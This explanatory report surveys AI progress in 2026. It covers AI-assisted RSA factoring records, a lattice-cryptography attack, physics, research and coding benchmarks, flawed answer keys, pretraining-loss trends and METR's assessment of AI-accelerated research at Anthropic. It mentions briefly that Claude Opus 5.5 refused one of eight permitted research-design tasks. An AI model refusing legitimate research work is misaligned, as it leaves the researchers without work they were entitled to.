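RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. Anyone can check a proposed solution by multiplying the two factors.

Until September 2026, the factoring record was RSA-250, a number with 829 binary digits (bits). A team that included Nadia Heninger factored it in 2020 with free software, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of the 862-bit RSA-260. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit RSA-896. Weis's *RSA-896* (2026) gives both 135-digit factors.

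A correct factor doesn't show how someone found it. Lu claimed to have used only "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had apparently not used AI. Later accounts say he used Devin, Cognition's coding agent.

Both records relied on the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size. It looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. A simpler relative of the method can factor 1649. The squares 41² and 43² leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, the squares 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and so 1649 divides

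114² − 80² = (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194.

The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

To factor a very large number, a program searches an enormous number of candidates for remainders that, like 32 and 200, are products of small primes. It then solves a huge system of equations to find a set of remainders whose product is a square. For the 2020 record, the search took the equivalent of about 2,450 years on one processor core, and solving the equations took another 250, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

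The 2026 records used this same method. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) explains that AI adapted the software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), managed the runs and tuned them. Factoring RSA-260 took about three weeks from the first prompt and used 13.5 GPU-years, worth about $400,000. Factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

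The costs also fit the old method. The time that the number field sieve needs to factor a number N grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, RSA-896 should take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and it took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years. The two runs may have used different chips, so the match is only approximate, but a much better algorithm would probably have caused a larger departure from the formula. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit number, the recommended minimum today, is about 35 billion times harder. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also reports this 35-billion-fold gap, which better engineering alone will not close.

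No human had factored either number, but experts knew how to do it. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible". The agents mainly saved time. The *Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates that they finished four to eight times sooner than people would have.

In November, Google DeepMind's agents went somewhat further, working with cryptographers to find cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Larger keys remained secure.

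Later that month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source of the rumour. These papers prove the known running time of the number field sieve without relying on unproven assumptions, but they don't make the sieve faster. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to unpublished findings about cryptography, so outsiders can't rule out that a new method exists.

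### A new algorithm for lattice problems

On November 30, Anthropic published an attack that did involve a new algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model. The attack concerns lattice cryptography, which engineers designed to resist quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. The standard systems use lattices with extra symmetry, which keeps the keys short but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

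Claude's algorithm would let a quantum computer solve certain problems about these structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. An algorithm can be a large theoretical advance like this and still have no practical use. As an illustration, suppose the best known method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and a quasi-polynomial method takes n^(log₂ n). At n = 1,024, the number of steps falls from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, which is still far too many to carry out.

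The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break the two American standards based on such lattices, though it expects the attack to improve. Otto writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that the result only slightly weakens the mathematics behind the standards. An MIT cryptographer quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

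No quantum computer is nearly large enough to run this algorithm, so Lean checked proofs of the mathematics and cryptographers judged the practical consequences. This check was much more demanding than multiplying two primes, and the result was more original than the factoring records. Similar results came earlier, in July, when Anthropic researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a significant weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

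### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

You can check a proposed factor by dividing, but checking an answer to a physics problem usually requires solving the problem separately and comparing the results. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 research-level problems with unpublished answers that would be easy to compare but hard to guess. They estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer.

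The problems extend known results and do not require new theories. One is to calculate the Page time of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, which is when the information that has fallen in starts to come back out. An earlier paper contains the calculation for five dimensions. A solver would normally find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote the earlier paper, took about a day to do this.

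Experts can write the same formula in many ways, so the team asked for numbers wherever possible. If a problem called for a formula, they gave specific values for its variables and graded the resulting number. They ran each of five agents on every problem twice, once with web search and once without. Most problems had an eight-hour time limit.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without it | Average cost per problem, with search |
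|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | – |

Each agent had only one run, so small differences mean little. An agent that could solve 93% of such problems would get 49 or more right about one time in eight. But the gap between Astra and the weaker agents is much too large to be luck. Some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. For example, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged on the black hole problem.

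Most agents did nearly as well without web search, even on problems that depended on detailed formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This helps explain why one agent could work in eleven areas of physics, even though few physicists could attempt problems in more than a handful.

No agent solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The person who set the problem started from the equation, so they knew something the solver had to guess. The intended answer also stretched the meaning of some words in the question.

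Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents match world experts at concrete calculations and may have surpassed them. No physicist took the test, so the human side of the comparison relies on the estimate of a day per problem. Astra is clearly cheaper, though, at under $3 a problem. The experts who wrote the problems sometimes used AI tools to solve them, so the team can't rule out that some answers leaked to the companies that train the models.

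*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a related test, grades each part of a solution against a detailed marking scheme. In 43 problems, a model must work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Five models solved between 19% and 74% of these in full without tools. With tools, four of them solved more in full, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument, which a test that checks only the final number would not penalise. The models and problems differ from those in TheoPhysEval, so we can't attribute the lower scores to the stricter marking alone.

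### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they rechecked them with the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, Astra's answers matched in every case.

If four of the 50 answers in a key are wrong, a flawless model scores 92%. A model can score higher only by repeating the key's mistakes, so from that point on the benchmark measures the key's accuracy as much as the model's. This problem may already be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

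Experts can repair an answer key by rechecking each answer where it disagrees with a strong model. They need to recognise a better solution, which is usually easier than finding one. But if they recheck only disagreements, they will miss cases where the key and the model share a mistake, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty formula in a published paper. A second calculation by a different method would be more likely to catch these. Factoring avoids this problem because anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them, without knowing the answer in advance.

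### Designing experiments on AI models

In machine-learning research, the checker is often an experiment. To test a new training method, a researcher trains a model with it and measures the result, which may take hours. Choosing experiments well therefore saves a lot of computing.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models make these choices. Its eight tasks include selecting training text, training small language models, predicting human preferences and making models resistant to malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't train on them. Each task has a numerical score, and experts don't come close to any maximum.

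The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out on one GPU, and the model reads the resulting report and decides what to try next. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of GPU time and last up to 120 hours.

Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, with at least two people on each task. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the human benchmark.

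The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed ÷ GPU time the model needed to reach the same score.

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The comparison uses the final score of whichever attempt did worse.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were few tasks and the results varied enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the GPU, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in pay. On these tasks, then, the model was superhuman on roughly equal terms and much cheaper. But it was compared with the best of a few experts on each task, who may not have been the best in the world.

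Between 2023 and December 2025, the leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (95% range: 1.7 to 5 months). The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' and ignoring computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. So the recent models have mainly learned to reach a good result sooner, and the three-month figure overstates how quickly their best results are improving.

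Jaffe and Sherburn also had another Claude model classify the ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most submissions tuned a known recipe or combined published methods, and some changed a method's structure. None contained a component new to the literature, and the team found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts.

The experts didn't invent new methods either. About 20% of their submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified a published method. Within 40 hours of GPU time, combining known methods was evidently the best strategy for everyone. The tasks therefore don't show whether models would be worse than people at inventing new methods when a problem requires it.

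### Code that a maintainer would accept

Many coding benchmarks run a model's code against hidden automated tests. The tests take seconds to run, but code can pass them and still be too poor to keep. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known of these benchmarks, no longer measured progress. Models had seen some of its problems in training and, as with the physics answer key, many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

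Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change into the official version. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the original edition had 150 tasks based on open-source software, and more than 20 maintainers helped write them. Each task took 40 hours of work. Cognition found that the benchmark accepted bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another well-known test.

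For each task, an agent receives a copy of the project and a description of one problem, then works without help. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version uses hidden tests to check how the changed program behaves and a marking scheme written by the maintainers to check the rest, including whether the change breaks existing features, builds without errors and follows the project's style and conventions. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one is serious enough for a maintainer to reject the change. A solution passes only if it meets all of these criteria.

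An agent can therefore fix the reported fault and still fail, perhaps because its change breaks another feature or ignores how the rest of the project is organised. These failures matter to maintainers, who will have to understand and repair the code for years.

Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest figure in Anthropic's comparison. The original FrontierCode had separate figures for the score and the share of solutions that passed, so 49.1% may not be the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

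The maintainers set the standard, but we can't tell from their marking schemes how a person would score. The fair comparison would be with skilled programmers who are new to the project, are given the same problem description and get no feedback before submitting. They would probably miss some conventions too, since maintainers often ask contributors for changes before accepting their work. Without that comparison, we know from the 49.1% score that the model has a lot of room to improve, but not whether it is better or worse than people.

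### Designing antibodies

A laboratory test is slower than any of these checks, but it can be more objective than a maintainer's opinion. An antibody is a protein that attaches to a particular target, such as part of a virus. Designing one is a defined problem because a laboratory can make it and measure whether it attaches.

*Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Chai Discovery, 2025) tested the specialist system Chai-2 on 52 targets, with up to 20 antibody designs for each. About 16% of the designs attached to their target, and half of the targets had at least one success. Design and testing took less than two weeks. If every design had the same 16% chance, 20 designs would almost always include a success, so some targets must have been much harder than others. Newer systems may well do better.

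Chai-2 is not a reasoning model, and no human designers attempted the same targets under the same limits. But its results show that an expensive check can be good enough when a system needs only a few attempts. A laboratory can test 20 designs in one round, but it could not test millions, which is how many attempts a model might make at a programming problem.

### What happens when a model can't see its score

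These comparisons can't isolate the effect of how hard results are to check, because the tasks also differ in difficulty, the models tested and the human benchmark. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this effect more directly on four of their research tasks. They kept the tasks the same but hid the scoring method, so the models were no longer told how well each attempt had done.

When scores were hidden, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human benchmark came from experts who could see their scores. If hiding the scores would have slowed the experts just as much, the models' position relative to people would not have changed.

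To compensate, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data might look like and looked for similar public data. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data for testing, but the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. A stronger model may therefore have less need for a ready-made checker, because it can build a better substitute. Researchers have also proposed ways to train models without a reliable checker.

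The models were worse than the experts at judging how far to trust a score. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake a lucky result for progress. This weakness would matter more in research where each measurement is noisy or expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to have little noise, and scoring usually took under ten minutes, so they warn that the models' lead may be smaller in real AI research.

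Weak checkers also make superhuman performance harder to detect. Astra's correct answers counted as mistakes until physicists rechecked their own answers, and a maintainer's marking scheme could penalise an unfamiliar design for differing from the expected one, even if it is better. Some of the apparent decline in performance from physics to code may therefore come from the tests.

The evidence suggests that AI systems depend partly on good checkers. They seem to work less efficiently without quick feedback, but the difficulty of checking a result does not strictly limit what they can find. For example, the lattice algorithm was far harder to check than the factors of RSA-896, and it was the more original discovery.

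## Where the gains of 2026 came from

AI systems improved so much in 2026 because the models themselves got better. The tools for checking their answers, such as Lean, answer keys and test suites, already existed. Companies usually keep secret why their models improved, but in November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of their models going back to 2022 and 2023. These measurements are the most direct public evidence on whether the gains came from more computation, steady refinement or a breakthrough.

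### How well a model predicts text

Researchers can test a model after pretraining by giving it text it has never seen. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss:

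L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.46 would get the same score. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

A model that predicts tokens well can also be used to compress them well, because a program can give shorter codes to the tokens the model assigns higher probability. A token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits. A million tokens take up about 1.43 million bits at a log-perplexity of 0.99, and about 1.10 million at 0.76.

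Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this ability is the main source of progress in AI. He thinks the many techniques developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November 2026. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

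GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 then began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The differences compound with each token, so over a program of 1,000 tokens, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the probability that the model assigns to the whole text about 10⁶⁵ times higher.

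Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody knows what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the OpenAI figures for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The exact ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. The figure of seven is rough because the series has only 13 models,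 few of them from after February 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from what the company did after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, in February 2026.

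More computation, better methods, AI systems doing some of the research, or a quirk of the test text could have caused the break.

The test text raises a reasonable concern because it is code, and developers have trained recent models on more code. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection and suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. AI models may also have written some of the code in the sample, and later models might predict such code unusually easily.

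In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested part of this objection on models that anyone can download. He measured their log-perplexity on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, so code is probably a fair sample in general, although this doesn't show that OpenAI's particular sample is.

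A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also distort the comparison. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, each token is longer and harder to guess. A model that scored 0.91 before would now score 1.01, even though it predicts the whole text equally well. Without a correction, the years of slow progress would look slower than they were. Mowshowitz could not tell whether OpenAI had corrected for the change.

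gw (2026), a forum writer on AI, offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't require a sudden acceleration in research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used computing power it previously couldn't use well. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is better.

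Anthropic's figures give gw some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki. The two companies use different test text, so we can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was almost flat. If so, some of the break in OpenAI's curve came from OpenAI catching up on delayed improvements.

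gw's account also makes a prediction. A backlog runs out, so OpenAI's loss should soon start to fall more slowly. Pachocki expects otherwise, and writes that a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. His wording suggests that he credits the recent gains to several advances in method, but he doesn't say what they were.

Raschka would like to see the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish between the explanations. If the models from before and after February 2026 lay on one smooth curve, more computation would be enough to explain the drop. If the later models reached a lower loss with the same computation, OpenAI must have found better methods. To learn whether one large idea or many small ones made the difference, OpenAI would have to remove the changes one at a time and retrain,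 as Gundlach and colleagues did for the methods of 2012 to 2023. OpenAI may well have done this privately, but it has published neither the graph nor the experiments.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Log-perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns afterwards. Pachocki partly accepts this limit, noting that written reasoning does not lower a model's log-perplexity. Kaplan thinks it is a serious gap. He compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models.

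| Model | Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | yes | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also predict text almost equally well, but score 130, 133 and 140.

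Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. At the slower pace, closing the gap between GPT-4o and o1 would have taken about two and a half years.

GPT-4.5 is close to a natural experiment on the effect of a larger pretraining run, because OpenAI made it much larger than its predecessors but did not train it to reason at length. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, while o3 scored 22 points higher with a base model hardly better than GPT-4o's. In early 2025, then, reinforcement learning was a far more effective way to improve a model than a larger pretraining run.

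That makes reasoning trained with reinforcement learning the best candidate for a breakthrough in this period, although enough extra pretraining might have produced the same gain. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, log-perplexity fell by 0.028 and the index score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a model without reasoning would have needed a log-perplexity of about 0.84 to match o3, and OpenAI went below 0.8 in 2026. This extrapolates from only two models, and base models of that quality might still be poor at long chains of argument. But pretraining alone might have reached o3's level about a year later, at a much higher cost.

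AECI rises whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes rare successes reliable, so the 2025 pass@k dispute over which it does also matters little here.

Ivanov tried to measure how much of the progress comes from outside pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted the equation

index = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date),

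where c is the yearly gain among models that predict text equally well. He found c to be 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress (52%) came from something other than better prediction. That half includes reinforcement learning, but also longer working at the time of use and, perhaps, training on the written solutions of stronger models. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' models.

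A capable model can also have a high loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its log-perplexity is infinite, yet it could be as capable as we like. Kaplan makes the same point about ordinary training choices, which can change log-perplexity without changing what the model can do. Both were criticising Pachocki's suggestion that companies should agree limits on log-perplexity to slow AI development, but the point applies equally to using it to explain where abilities came from.

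The benefits of reinforcement learning are uneven. Epoch AI checked whether progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on four measures of ability, and found that it did on three. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has no tools and only five chances to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, models improved fastest where they could practise with plenty of attempts and feedback.

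### Better methods or more computation?

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. As evidence, he discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many took far fewer, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

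Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, a Claude model at the top of Kaplan's range used five times as much computation as a model three years older. People who have used both would find the difference in capability too large for that increase to explain.

Estimated algorithmic progress accounts for the rest of the gap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three roughly similar estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Another estimate is threefold, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold in 2025. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used benchmark results rather than pretraining loss, so their figure can include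 gains from reinforcement learning, which may be one reason it is higher.

Over three years, a threefold yearly improvement in methods compounds to 27 times, and a sixfold one to 216 times. Combined with a fivefold increase in computation, the total gain is equivalent to using 135 or 1,080 times as much computation with the old methods. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 67% of the total gain at the low estimate and 77% at the high one, so Kaplan's claim holds across the whole range of estimates, at least for Claude models of this size.

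These totals can't show whether there was a breakthrough, because a sixfold gain could come from one new idea or from about 90 changes that each improved efficiency by 2%. Outsiders don't even have a list of the changes for the 2026 models.

Finding better methods takes computing power, because researchers have to train many trial models. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's computers could perhaps have trained one of Anthropic's models if it had known the methods, but it might not have been able to discover them.

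### Ord's prediction of a slowdown

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to drive progress. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI had released with o1, which plotted accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, against computation on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in the computation used to answer questions, but only from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning.

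Each tenfold increase in training therefore bought roughly half as many percentage points as a tenfold increase at the time of use. To get the same improvement, a company would need twice as many tenfold increases in training, so

an F-fold increase at the time of use ≈ an F²-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

For a hundredfold increase, that is 100², or 10,000 times the training.

Ord thought that companies had not yet felt this cost because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. Once both stages cost 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord argued that the leading companies had reached about that point in 2025, so the easy gains were over.

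The charts are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. They cover one model and one school mathematics contest, and OpenAI put no numbers on the computation axes. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a gain of one percentage point means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. The two kinds of computation also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning. Most importantly, the charts show the effect of adding computation to one recipe from 2024, and a better recipe would raise accuracy at every level of computation.

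Overall progress did not slow. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 1.24 points a month in both periods. The mathematical results of the following months make a late slowdown even less plausible.

This doesn't refute Ord's estimate of how much compute reinforcement learning needs. Pretraining at OpenAI began to improve quickly in February 2026, about when the slowdown it predicts should have become visible, so faster gains from pretraining could have hidden slower gains from reinforcement learning. That is consistent with METR's finding of no break in the capability indices when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster. We might have expected a break if everything else had continued as before.

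In a note of December 5, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that benchmark scores depend on both how well a model predicts text and how efficiently it uses extra reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time. The note describes this as a possibility, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If the explanation is correct, the steady rise of the index since 2024 has had at least two sources, with reinforcement learning providing most of the gains at first and pretraining contributing more later.

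Ord's argument cannot be tested directly because no leading company has published how much computation it spent on reinforcement learning for each model.

### How much of the research AI does

AI systems may have produced some of the better methods. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is not independent, because Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models.

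If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no other help, projects would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be lower because Claude's part takes time, or higher because Claude also helps people with the remaining 74%. Researchers report larger gains in surveys. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about four times at Anthropic and about two times in its own study, but advises great caution about both.

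METR studied the question from inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks are close to what this report calls defined problems.

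The main estimate is that AECI grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made growth about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and says that other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

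A simpler candidate for those other factors is large-scale reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore have come from reinforcement learning too, a year later.

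Kaplan's figures are some evidence against this. Claude Sonnet gained 10 points between June 2024 and February 2025 with hardly any change in loss, so Anthropic was already making quick progress outside pretraining before its models are supposed to have sped up. But three models are too few to settle this, and the two explanations could both be partly right. TasteVal, in which Claude chose experiments more efficiently than recruited experts, at least makes it plausible that AI was contributing by late 2026.

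Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI labour caused the acceleration, a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet prevented extra labour from helping, and that otherwise progress must have become easier for a given amount of research. Davidson still thinks computing power could become the bottleneck later.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) This is the best evidence from inside an AI company against Ord's slowdown, but readers can't examine most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)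 discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's public statements have been less complete than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

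Anthropic described the redactions as protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, the company has useful methods that its rivals lack. Outsiders can't tell whether these amount to one new idea on the scale of the transformer or a long list of improvements that any good laboratory would eventually find. They also don't know which changes made OpenAI's loss fall so quickly, how much computation each model took, or which changes originated with an AI system. The published figures show that methods improved a great deal and that reinforcement learning had a very large effect, but only the companies have the records that could show whether there was a breakthrough in 2026.

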